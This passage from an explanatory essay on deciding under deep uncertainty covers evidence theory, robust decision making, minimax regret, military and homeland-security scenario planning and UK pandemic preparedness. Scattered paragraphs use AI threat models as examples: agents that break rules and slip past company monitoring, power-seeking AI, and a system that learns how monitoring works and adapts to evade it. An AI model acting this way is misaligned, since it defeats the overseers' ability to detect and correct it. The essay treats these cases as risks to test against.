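Rough weights are enough when every reasonable weight leads to the same decision. But suppose a regulator can afford inspectors in AI companies or backup systems for hospitals, but not both. The choice may depend on how much weight the power-seeking theory gets, and nobody can show what that weight should be. Some analysts respond by giving up on a single probability and instead stating how strong the evidence is on each side, or looking for a measure that works tolerably well whichever theory is right.

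### Whether every uncertainty has a probability

The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1937 that some matters have no calculable probability. *Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective* quotes a passage in which he wrote "We simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years, and contrasted both with roulette.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make a similar case about AI. Forecasters can estimate a probability from how often something happened in similar cases, but no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. They can also calculate a probability from a theory, but there is no adequate theory of how AI would cause extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the estimates lack the justification that legitimate policymaking requires.

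Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of confidence, so they think someone can have one even without data. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. Bayesians also commonly argue that people reveal their probabilities when they act. Suppose a regulator can buy a safeguard that costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. If the regulator cares only about average costs, buying it makes sense only if the chance of the loss is above 1%. A regulator who refuses to state a probability must still decide whether to buy the safeguard, and so acts as if the chance were above or below 1%.

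This argument is hard to refute, but buying the safeguard shows only that the regulator treats the chance as higher than 1%, which could mean 2% or 60%. The regulator can accept the Bayesian argument and still decline to publish a single figure, because the decision depends only on whether the chance is above 1%.

### Belief and plausibility

Evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, keeps ignorance separate from evidence. Lohn recommends it for AI risk. An expert divides one unit of confidence among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I), written as the triplet [C, N, I].

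Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it:

belief = C

plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

Lohn's partly seen die has one face with a star, two blank faces and three hidden faces, so its triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The three defensible answers for the chance of rolling a star are its belief (1/6), its probability (1/3, the share of stars among the visible faces) and its plausibility (4/6, the chance if all the hidden faces have stars).

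Ignorance can also come from doubts about a source. In another of Lohn's examples, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The accusation justifies an 80% belief in Mustard's guilt, but the other 20% is not evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness can still be right.

Two experts can both give a 25% probability of an AI catastrophe, one with solid evidence and the other with almost none:

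| Triplet | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

The second expert can't rule out a catastrophe, and new research could change the expert's estimate to almost any value. A government listening to the second expert therefore has a stronger reason to pay for research.

The second expert's 25% also depends heavily on the formula, which ignores the 99.6% assigned to ignorance. Another common formula splits that 99.6% equally between the two outcomes, which gives 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. When ignorance is this large, the probability depends mostly on the choice of formula.

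Lohn points out that the sceptical and concerned groups in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues could have had the same belief in catastrophe. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] match the groups' starting probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, and both have a belief of 0.05%. If those were the real triplets, the groups would disagree only about how strong the case against catastrophe is and how much they don't know.

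The groups' stated reasons make this unlikely, since past extinctions are evidence for catastrophe and the usual slowness of change is evidence against it. But nobody asked the participants for triplets. Lohn suggests that anyone who asks for a probability also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

### Combining two experts

Dempster's rule combines triplets from independent sources. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Suppose each is also certain that the rest of the probability belongs to "no catastrophe", so that their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. The analyst multiplies the parts together:

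both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03

both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

they contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

The analyst then discards the contradictions and divides the other two figures by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 so they sum to 1. The result is [0.042, 0.958, 0].

The combined figure of 4.2% is well below both experts' estimates because the rule treats each estimate as separate evidence against catastrophe. That makes sense if the experts have studied different things, but much less sense if they have read the same papers, as many AI experts have. For that case, Lohn suggests a version of logarithmic pooling, which in Lohn's example gives a belief between those of the two experts.

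Yager's rule, a rival to Dempster's, adds the contradictions to ignorance instead of discarding them. The results also depend on what the experts meant by the other 85% and 80%:

| Meaning of the other 85% and 80% | Dempster's rule: belief, plausibility | Yager's rule: belief, plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 0.32, 1 | 0.32, 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 0.042, 0.042 | 0.03, 0.32 |
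| Certainty of no catastrophe, but the analyst treats each expert as only 30% reliable | 0.078, 0.58 | 0.076, 0.59 |

The same two percentages can therefore produce a belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. An analyst who has only the percentages can't tell which row applies.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that Dempster's rule can give absurd results when experts strongly disagree. In his example, which *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example* works through, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, and the product of their probabilities for it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The analyst discards all the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest to total 1, which means dividing 0.0001 by 0.0001. The rule therefore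 makes the tumour certain, though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

Structural disagreement about AI could produce the same result. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that a catastrophe would come from power-seeking AI, another is 99% sure that it would come from criminals, and both give 1% to a software accident. Combining their views with Dempster's rule would give 100% to the accident.

*Zadeh Example* reports a 2005 reply by R. Haenni, who argued that the trouble comes from how people model the case rather than from the rule. Each doctor in the example gives the other's diagnosis no chance, which is reckless. If the analyst allows a 10% chance that each doctor is unreliable, and treats that share as ignorance, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion a belief of about 47% each and the tumour about 1%. This result is much more sensible, but it depends on the analyst's choice of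 10%.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2002) surveys some of the many other ways to handle conflict. Lohn concedes that different techniques can give "strange and varied outcomes", and that this is an important shortcoming. Triplets are more useful for asking experts what they mean than for merging their answers. Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of Dempster-Shafer theory, grants that it suits the way people summarise observations.

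An analyst can also read belief and plausibility as the two ends of an interval. *The Logical Foundations Of Evidential Reasoning* shows that they correspond to lower and upper probabilities, the limits within which the true probability must lie. Lohn warns that this reading can fail after an analyst has combined conflicting sources. An interval can also be too wide to settle a decision. The second expert's interval runs from 0.1% to 99.7%, so the regulator can't use it to judge whether the chance of a loss is above 1%.

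### Starting from the options

Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making at RAND. Analysts using this method test the options first and argue about probabilities only if the choice depends on them.

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes four steps:

1. The people involved agree on the goals, the options and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts run each option through a computer model many times, with different assumptions about the future each time.
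3. They search the results for clusters of futures in which an option does badly.
4. Decision-makers compare the options' strengths and weaknesses, then choose one or go back to the first step with a better idea.

In the third step, called scenario discovery, software looks for a few simple limits on the inputs, such as "river flow below a certain level", that separate the failures from the successes. These limits define the scenario, so it comes from the test results, whereas in ordinary scenario planning someone picks the axes before testing any plan.

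A company might use this method to test whether its monitoring would stop a misbehaving AI agent. It could vary how often the agent breaks rules, what share of violations the monitoring software catches and how long staff take to respond. It might find that the safeguard usually fails if the software misses more than 40% of violations and staff take longer than a day. The company would then model that scenario in detail. Someone who doubts that AI agents would seek power could also accept the scenario, because an agent might break rules through incompetence.

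### The Colorado River

Seven American states and Mexico share the Colorado River, and users hold rights to more water than it reliably supplies. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012) tested how the system would perform up to 2060. The agency simulated thousands of futures by combining four sets of possible river flows with different levels of demand and two sets of rules for running the reservoirs after 2026. The flows were drawn from historical records, reconstructions of the distant past and climate models.

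One test was whether the upper states would let enough water past Lee Ferry, in Arizona, for the states downstream. A failure was any ten-year period in which deliveries fell below 75 million acre-feet. (An acre-foot is the volume of water that covers an acre to a depth of one foot.) With no new measures, about 19% of the simulated futures had at least one failure.

Scenario discovery showed that most of these failures occurred when the river's flow averaged below 13.8 million acre-feet a year over the whole period and below 11.2 million in the driest eight years. These two conditions had a coverage of 85%, meaning that 85% of the failures met both, and a density of 87%, meaning that 87% of the futures that met both were failures. In a set of 1,000 futures with 190 failures, about 186 futures would meet both conditions, and 162 of those would be failures. The other 28 failures would not meet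 both conditions.

The level of demand and the reservoir rules made little difference to this type of failure, so people who disagreed about population growth could set that argument aside when discussing Lee Ferry and concentrate on the flow.

The Bureau of Reclamation then tested four packages of measures, such as reusing wastewater, desalinating seawater and conserving water. The simulations added measures only as conditions worsened. Without the packages, Lake Mead fell below 1,000 feet above sea level in 19% of the years from 2041 to 2060. Southern Nevada's water authority could not pump below that level at the time. With the packages, the share fell to between 3% and 6%.

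One package favoured reliable supplies, and another favoured low energy use and less environmental damage. A third contained only the measures these two shared. It was the cheapest of the four and still cut the share to 6%. People with different priorities could have started on those shared measures without settling their disagreement. The packages also raised flood risk, because fuller reservoirs have less room for floodwater. Under the largest package, the share of years with dangerously high flows below Hoover Dam rose from 1% to 4%.

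The 19% and 6% are shares of the simulated years, so they depend on which futures the agency simulated and how often. The agency repeated some runs so that each of the four sets of river flows counted equally, which is a choice of weights. It then tried other weights and found only modest differences in the conditions that scenario discovery identified. An AI assessor should run the same check, because a scenario that appears under only one set of weights still depends on a disputed choice.

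The study did not solve the shortage. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) cites the drought's unexpected length and severity as evidence that the river's planners face deep uncertainty. The Las Vegas Review-Journal later reported that Lake Mead was 31% full and that water managers expected it to fall below its 2022 record low.

The river was also an easier case than AI. The states disagreed about how much water would come, but they could use one simulation of how it moves through the dams. AI experts have no shared simulation of how a capable system leads to disaster. An assessor would need at least one model for each mechanism, and would have to test every safeguard in each one.

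### Choosing by regret

Regret is a simple way to compare options when two models give different answers. It is the difference between an option's loss and the loss from the best option in the same future. Suppose a government can afford one of three measures. Measure A tightens controls inside AI companies, B strengthens hospitals and power grids, and C slows the release of new models. In one theory, the danger is AI that seeks power. In the other, it is accidents and attacks as AI spreads through unprepared institutions. The losses here are invented, in billions of dollars:

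| Measure | Loss if AI seeks power | Loss if institutions are unprepared | Regret if AI seeks power | Regret if institutions are unprepared | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 80 | 10 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| C | 35 | 40 | 25 | 30 | 30 |

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret rule, which is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is C, which is never the best measure, but which the government would never regret by more than $30 billion.

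The government can also calculate the expected losses without fixing a weight. If w is the weight on the power-seeking theory, they are:

A: 10w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 80w

B: 80w + 10(1 − w) = 10 + 70w

C: 35w + 40(1 − w) = 40 − 5w

C has a lower expected loss than B if w is above 0.40, and a lower one than A if w is below 0.67. Two experts who give the power-seeking theory weights of 0.42 and 0.65 can therefore agree on C. They only have to agree that the weight is between 0.40 and 0.67.

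An expert who gives power-seeking a weight of 2% has good reason to object to this choice, because they expect losses of $11.4 billion with B and $39.9 billion with C. But the dispute is now narrower. The government only needs to know whether the weight is above or below 40%, which is an easier question than whether it is 2% or 50%.

The Bayesian reply applies to minimax regret too, since choosing C amounts to acting as if the weight were between 0.40 and 0.67. The objection would be stronger if C were a little worse and lost 50 under both theories. Its largest regret would be 40, so it would still win under minimax regret. But A has an expected loss below 50 whenever w is above 0.50, and B does whenever w is below 0.57, so at every weight at least one of them beats C. A cautious government might still prefer a certain loss of 50 to a gamble between 10 and 90. It should say that caution is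 the reason, because no weight on the theories would justify the choice.

### What the analyst leaves out or puts in

The results of all these methods depend on which options the analyst includes. If nobody had thought of C, the government would have chosen B under the minimax rule, with a possible regret of $70 billion.

Adding a bad option can also change the choice between two others. Suppose measure X loses 0 under one theory and 60 under the other, while Y loses 50 and 20. X's largest regret is 40 and Y's is 50, so X is chosen. Now someone proposes Z, which loses 100 and 0. Z is a poor choice, but it lowers the best possible loss under the second theory from 20 to 0. That raises X's largest regret to 60, so Y is chosen instead. An interest group could exploit this by proposing a measure it doesn't want.

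Adding an absurd future can have the same effect. Suppose that in one such future, slowing the release of new models lets a hostile state build a decisive weapon first, and A loses 60, B loses 70 and C loses 150. C's largest regret rises to 90, so the minimax rule now leads to B. This happens even if everyone gives the new future one chance in a million, because the rule ignores probabilities. A future that unlikely would hardly affect any expected loss.

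Analysts can avoid choosing weights by picking the option that does acceptably well in the most futures, but the result then depends on how many futures of each kind they simulate. Suppose a defence fails if criminals launch more than 100 serious attacks a year. If the analyst tries numbers spread evenly from 0 to 200, the defence fails in half the futures. If the analyst extends the range to 1,000 without any new evidence about criminals, the defence fails in 90% of them.

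*Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* examines this problem for hundreds of water rights holders in the Colorado River Basin. Analysts often sample futures evenly and treat the uncertain factors as independent, hoping to avoid favouring any forecast. These choices are also assumptions that can influence which factors seem most important and which policies seem most robust.

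If the analyst drops absurd futures before starting, somebody has to decide which ones are absurd. A sceptic might drop the future in which AI seeks power, and measure B would then be the obvious choice. This brings back the dispute over which scenarios to include, which the analyst was trying to avoid. Robust decision making makes it easier to keep a disputed mechanism in, because once someone has built a rough model of it, another thousand runs take little extra work. People who believe in the mechanism should help build that model, since a sceptic might leave out the steps that worry them most.

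## The record of defence and homeland security scenarios

Military planners have argued for decades over which futures are too unlikely to prepare for, and some of their choices can now be compared with what happened. In the early twentieth century, American officers wrote plans for wars with Japan (Orange), Germany (Black) and the United Kingdom (Red). The United States later fought Japan and Germany but not the United Kingdom. Planners now have far more data, but each military service's budget depends on which wars the Pentagon prepares for.

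### How scenarios set the size of the forces

After the Cold War, the Pentagon sized its forces mainly to fight two regional wars at about the same time, one with Iraq and one with North Korea. If one war requires 100 bombers and the other requires 80, the country needs 180 when the wars overlap, but only 100 when the second starts after the first ends. An assumption about timing can therefore affect the size of the force more than careful modelling of either war.

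According to National Defense University Press, one commission found the two-war yardstick useful for deciding which forces to keep as the Cold War ended. The Hart-Rudman Commission complained that the yardstick did not produce the capabilities needed for the more varied crises then occurring.

In the 1990s each military service also wrote its own scenarios, which tended to favour the forces it already wanted, so the defence secretary had no objective way to judge whether to buy more ships or more fighter aircraft. In 2002 the Pentagon created a common process, later named Support for Strategic Analysis. The secretary's policy office wrote each scenario, including the threat, the American objectives and the main assumptions. The Joint Staff described how American forces would fight, and the office now called Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) worked out the units needed. The services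 helped with every step and used the results to plan their budgets.

Fitzsimmons (2019), in *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon*, drew on interviews and his own work in the process to explain why the Pentagon's scenario planning struggled. People argued about how likely a scenario had to be before it deserved a plan, and nobody could prove anyone else wrong. They also argued about whether the United States would really send troops to a given continent and how much parking space an ally would offer at an airport. Officials insisted that the scenarios were only "starting points for analysis", but few people had time to do the analysis, so the scenarios often became the conclusions.

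### What the wish for agreement did

*Defense Strategy* (2019), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), concluded that the Pentagon's process for developing scenarios had not given senior leaders the support they needed to decide what forces to buy. GAO staff reviewed the Pentagon's guidance, the scenarios and related products developed since 2012, and the services' own studies, and they interviewed officials.

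Part of the trouble was that the services wanted enough detail to run their computer models, and officials wanted everyone involved to agree. Building and approving the most detailed product for a single threat took one to two years. CAPE gave up making new ones in 2012, and the Joint Staff stopped writing its part in 2015. By September 2018, the most detailed product was not available for any threat.

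The services also used their role in the process to get the forces they favoured into the common starting point. Officials told GAO that the services were reluctant to conduct or share bolder studies in case the results put their own forces at risk. All four services tended to assume their units would be ready for war, although rebuilding readiness was expected to take at least four years. They seldom tested what would happen if such assumptions were wrong.

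When they did test one, the result could be useful. The Air Force found that it could reduce risk if it held its purchases of F-35 fighters steady, instead of increasing them, and spent the savings on munitions.

Fitzsimmons describes how planners compromised on the scenarios. If the Army and the Marines both wanted a mission, the planners gave each some of it. If a swarm of drones looked like the best way to attack a target but official doctrine didn't cover drone swarms, they chose another method. An AI company whose safety, product and legal teams must all approve a scenario could end up with a similar set, limited to scenarios that embarrass nobody.

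The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations but disputed parts of its diagnosis. It said that the process was sound but badly carried out, and that the services did routinely test their assumptions internally. It also objected to the word "consensus", preferring "coordinated", because the rules had never required consensus. GAO replied that it had reported a desire for consensus, not a requirement. GAO's argument seems stronger, since people can water down a scenario to keep their colleagues happy even when no rule requires them to agree.

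In April 2021 the Pentagon set up an Analysis Working Group with broad authority to assess studies independently. In a February 2022 memo, the Pentagon told analysts to include at least one case based on the common starting point, to expect others that depart from it, and to give leaders several options instead of one recommendation. GAO has closed all three of its recommendations as implemented, though it notes that the memo does not explicitly require anyone to keep the scenarios up to date.

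These rules encourage variety within a study, but they have not stopped one scenario from dominating. In *Beyond The Taiwan Scenario*, Lee (2025) writes that American planning has focused narrowly on a large Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and that supporters of this focus believe preparing for the worst case prepares the country for anything easier. Lee, who works at RAND, thinks preparing for an invasion is sensible. But the scenario assumes a short war, and planners who rely on it may neglect a long war or one fought elsewhere. American reactor regulators made a similar mistake when they concentrated on the largest pipe break.

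It is also unclear how much the scenarios affected the forces. CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington, found that four successive defence reviews added scenarios that let the services justify what they already planned to buy. In its view, real operations and budget cuts drove most of the big changes in the forces. The auditors quoted a 2016 Pentagon memo with much the same conclusion.

### Planning by capability

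In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), Davis, another RAND researcher, objected to designing forces around one enemy and one scenario. He wanted planners to look for capabilities that would work in a wide range of circumstances, within a budget that forces them to choose.

The first step is to list scenarios by name. Davis gave 15 examples, including a Chinese attack on Taiwan, a Russian threat to the Baltic states and an American invasion to change a hostile regime. He thought such a list was mainly useful for stretching the imagination, because a name doesn't specify how much warning there would be or how well the enemy would fight. Planners should therefore identify a few difficult missions that come up in many scenarios, and test each mission under many conditions.

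One such mission was to stop an invading army from the air within 100 kilometres. Davis varied five things:

| Factor | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Speed of the invading army | 35 or 70 km a day |
| Armoured vehicles to destroy before it stops | 1,000 or 3,000 |
| Delay before aircraft can get past the air defences | 1 or 5 days |
| Vehicles destroyed per aircraft per day | 4 or 8 |
| Aircraft available on the first day | 100 or 200 |

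That makes 2⁵ = 32 cases. If the air defences hold for five days, even the slower army covers 5 × 35 = 175 kilometres before the first strike, so the defence fails however many aircraft are waiting. Someone who had studied only one scenario, with a one-day delay, might have bought more aircraft when the money should have gone on getting past the air defences faster.

The Pentagon adopted capabilities-based planning as official policy in 2001, but *Threats or Capabilities?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes it as "a hard sell". The most damaging criticism came from supporters of the ground forces during the long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

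As in robust decision making, someone still has to pick the missions and the range of each factor. Davis could assume everybody agreed on how aircraft stop tanks. An AI assessor could use the method to find out how quickly staff must respond to a rogue agent, but people who doubt that agents will go rogue may not accept the mission.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge, a U.S. military exercise held in the summer of 2002, shows what can happen when a scenario produces an unwelcome result. U.S. Joint Forces Command spent $250 million on the exercise, which combined live troops with computer simulation and involved more than 13,500 personnel. It was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a theory that American forces could use superior information to win quickly. The *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* called it the most extensive and realistic assessment of the command's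 concepts so far.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the enemy side (Red) in the war game, a Gulf state that most people took to be Iraq or Iran. The head of the command had promised that Red could win. After the American side (Blue) sent an ultimatum, Van Riper assumed an attack was coming and struck first, with missiles from land, aircraft and commercial ships, and with speedboats full of explosives. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reports that 19 American ships sank, including the aircraft carrier. Van Riper said the attack took five or ten minutes.

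Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) describes how the controllers then put the fleet back in action. The document was not public until 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

A retired naval officer had used the simulation's results to judge the damage to each ship. The controllers recorded only four ships as destroyed, none a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that they had based their figure on the fewest losses that would let Blue carry on. The simulation had wrongly stopped some of Blue's defences from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft, but when the officer removed every hit from those missiles, only one ship was saved.

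From 29 July the controllers increasingly decided what Red did. They turned off Red's air defences near American flight routes. They also had Red's troops surrender on two of four disputed islands, because Blue lacked the forces to take all four.

Van Riper also wanted to use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused, saying this did not fit the Red commander's character, although Van Riper said the character he had been given was willing to do it. When Red asked again, the controllers said that Blue's response would involve information too secret for the exercise. Blue therefore never had to deal with a chemical attack, for reasons unrelated to how likely one was.

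The organisers had practical reasons for some of this. The live troops were available for a landing only during a 36-hour window, and Congress had required the exercise. Zenko argues that popular accounts rely too heavily on Van Riper, who already distrusted the theory and set out to discredit it. Blue also learned from its defeat and fought off later attacks. Van Riper himself considered some of the exercise's flaws minor, such as the one-sided fictional news coverage.

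Putting the ships back was reasonable, since ending a three-week exercise after ten minutes would have wasted most of it. But senior officers were wrong to treat what followed as proof when they told the press that the exercise had validated every major concept. The command later acknowledged in its own 752-page report that "the end state was scripted" and that rule changes may have given Blue an advantage. Similarly, if an AI agent gets past a company's monitoring in the first hour of a test, the company can fix the weakness and continue, but it should report what happened in that hour as a result.

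### Fifteen scenarios for the homeland

Civilian agencies were building their own set of scenarios at about the same time. In 2004 and 2005 the White House's Homeland Security Council and the Department of Homeland Security prepared 15 National Planning Scenarios, so that federal, state and local officials could work out what they would need in a disaster.

| Type | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological attacks | An improvised nuclear bomb, a "dirty bomb" |
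| Biological attacks | Anthrax, plague, contaminated food, a livestock disease |
| Chemical attacks | Blister agent, toxic industrial chemicals, nerve agent, a chlorine tank explosion |
| Other attacks | Homemade bombs, a cyberattack |
| Natural disasters | Pandemic influenza, an earthquake, a hurricane |

Twelve of the 15 scenarios are attacks, and ten involve CBRN weapons or materials. That mix is understandable a few years after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, but it would be a poor guide to how often American towns face each kind of emergency. Defenders could fairly answer that the scenarios were tests, not forecasts, and that extra hospital beds help after an earthquake as well as after a nerve agent attack. But the mix of scenarios also affects what people practise and buy, and a city can own plenty of protective suits and still have no plan for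 evacuating people without cars.

Choosing the right scenario was not enough to prepare the government for Hurricane Katrina. A major hurricane was already on the list of scenarios when Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005, but the government's response was widely judged a failure.

A presidential directive in 2011 moved national policy away from the fixed list. The government now sets out general capabilities the country needs, such as mass care and public warning. States and cities choose the threats that matter most to them, describe how each might unfold locally and set targets for coping with it. This resembles Davis's approach and lets a town on a flood plain prepare for floods, but it may also lead everyone to neglect a catastrophe that no single town considers its own problem.

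### An event tree for bioterrorism

The Department of Homeland Security also tried to calculate which biological attacks posed the greatest risk. Its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, in 2006, covered 28 disease-causing agents and toxins and used an event tree with more than a dozen stages. The tree started with how often terrorists would attempt an attack, then branched on the target, the agent and the method of release. Later branches covered how the group would obtain, produce and transport the agent, and whether the authorities would stop the attack. Other models estimated the casualties at the end of each path.

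There have been too few biological attacks to supply these probabilities, so the department asked experts for them, including for the terrorists' own choices. Here is a much shorter path with invented numbers. Terrorists start an attack once in ten years, choose a large city half the time, choose a particular agent 20% of the time, and avoid being stopped 30% of the time. The yearly chance of this attack is:

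0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.003

A path that has a 0.3% chance of occurring in a given year and would kill 10,000 people adds an average of 30 deaths a year to the total. The department could add up these averages for each agent and rank the agents by risk.

The National Research Council reviewed the method in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) and advised the department not to rely on it in its existing form. The reviewers found the mathematics needlessly complicated. Their more basic objection was that the method treated a terrorist's decision like a mechanical failure, even though terrorists can watch what a government does and change their plans. The reviewers wanted the department to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries with their own goals.

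### When the attacker can see the defences

Whether a model fixes the probability of each attack or lets terrorists adapt to defences can reverse a decision. Suppose an attack with agent A would kill 10,000 people and one with agent B would kill 8,000. Experts say terrorists would choose A 70% of the time and B the rest, so the average attack kills 9,400. The government can buy either a drug that cuts deaths from A to 1,000 but does nothing against B, or extra hospital capacity that cuts deaths from either agent by 40%. If the probabilities stay fixed, the drug is better, because the average attack kills 3,100 people with the drug and 5,640 with the extra capacity. If terrorists switch to whichever agent would then kill more people, the extra capacity is better, because an attack kills 8,000 people with the drug and 6,000 with the extra capacity.

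| Share of terrorists who adapt | Deaths avoided per attack with the drug | Deaths avoided per attack with hospital capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,300 | 3,760 |
| Half | 3,850 | 3,580 |
| All | 1,400 | 3,400 |

An event tree with fixed probabilities produces only the first row, where the drug looks much better. If all the terrorists adapt, hospital capacity saves more than twice as many lives as the drug.

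It is also a mistake to assume that every attacker makes the best possible choice. Many groups know little about the defences and can use only weapons they can make. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, tried and failed to cause mass casualties with biological agents before it attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995.

The department produced new editions of its assessment in 2008 and 2010, after the review. Barry Ezell, Steven Bennett and colleagues, one of them from the department, answered the critics in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that no single method was likely to be enough for assessing terrorism risk and compared event trees with several alternatives. An event tree can allow for some adaptation by attackers if the analyst asks experts for new probabilities each time the defences change. But the experts then have to work out the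 attacker's response, the part that most needs a model, in their heads.

Millennium Challenge 2002 showed how easily people misjudge an opponent's response. The controllers' staff assumed that once Blue destroyed Red's main communications, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* explains that Red had planned for this, using couriers for its most sensitive messages and flashing lights to direct aircraft. The staff accepted this only after detailed briefings.

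For AI, the right model depends on the disputed mechanism. An AI system that makes mistakes is fairly similar to a valve that can fail, so an event tree may describe it well. A system that can pursue its own goals against its developer's wishes may choose how to act after learning how the monitoring works, so fixed probabilities would overstate how well the monitoring works. An assessor who uses a single event tree for both implicitly sides with people who doubt that AI will seek power.

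### Judging a scenario whose event never came

Most of the 15 homeland scenarios have not happened on anything like the scale described. This is weak evidence against them, because they were meant to describe rare events. Preparation may also have deterred some attackers, and the record would look the same if those threats had never existed.

No systematic study seems to have scored war games and planning scenarios against later conflicts. RAND's *Force Planning Scenarios, 1945–2016* is a history of the scenarios behind America's ground forces and how planners used them. Most other judgements of the scenarios' accuracy are impressions. Robert Gates, the former defence secretary, liked to say of America's record since Vietnam in predicting its next war, "We have never once gotten it right." Fitzsimmons reports that two leading scholars of strategy, Lawrence Freedman and Colin Gray, broadly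 agree.

Scoring these scenarios against later events would be hard. Davis's list of 15 scenarios included an invasion to change a hostile regime a year before the United States invaded Iraq, but a list that long, with no probabilities attached, was likely to include something that happened. A fair test would need the scenarios planners rejected as well as those they kept, and many of these are classified.

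The 2026 war with Iran was a partial test of Van Riper's attack. His scenario proved a poor guide to how many ships would sink, but a good one to how much trouble cheap, dispersed weapons could cause a stronger navy. James Jackson, writing in June in CIMSEC's *Iran War Series*, reported that American warships had stopped nearly all the missiles, drones and swarming boats sent against them. A similar attack had overwhelmed the simulated fleet, but the exercise was set in 2007, so the real ships had up to 19 more years of technology. Iran's scattered missiles and boats had still largely survived, and the Strait of Hormuz remained closed after three months.

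It is easier to check whether a scenario changed a decision. The Pentagon's scenarios failed that test in 2011, when the president asked for $400 billion in savings over ten years. Officials had designed their newest scenarios for this kind of choice, but the Joint Staff and CAPE, which had both helped produce them, based their analysis on existing war plans and current operations instead. Fitzsimmons found that senior leaders thought the scenarios were too complicated, too speculative or the product of bureaucratic bargaining.

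An assessor can also run the same exercise twice. If a hospital loses track of half its patients in a simulated nerve agent attack, changes its procedures and loses track of a tenth the next year, the scenario has been useful even if nobody ever releases nerve agent in that city. But the second exercise has to include something the staff don't expect, or they may do better only because they remember the first one.

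## The record of pandemic scenarios and exercises

Pandemic planners have had a much clearer test than most military planners. British risk assessments had ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most serious potential civil emergency since 2005, and by 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared for a pandemic. Then a coronavirus killed more than 200,000 people there. A public inquiry chaired by Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, obtained the government's internal documents and questioned the people responsible, so outsiders can now see which scenarios the government chose and how it used them. In *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024) concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

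### Two worst cases and the gap between them

The British government groups similar risks together and plans for each group using one "reasonable worst case", a severe but plausible version of the risk. From 2014 to 2019 it had only two such scenarios for human infectious disease, an influenza pandemic and an "emerging infectious disease", meaning a new infection other than influenza.

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: other casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: other casualties |
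|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

Covid-19 killed about a thousand times as many people as died in the 2019 scenario for an emerging disease, and about a quarter as many as died in the influenza scenario.

To get into the assessment, a scenario had to be likely enough and had to represent its group. The second requirement caused this gap. Officials assumed that influenza could represent every pandemic, so they saw no need for a second pandemic scenario. The likelihood test in 2014 and 2016 excluded only risks with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. Even if officials had given a coronavirus pandemic only a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, its chance over five years would have been about 1 in 200, a hundred times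 the threshold.

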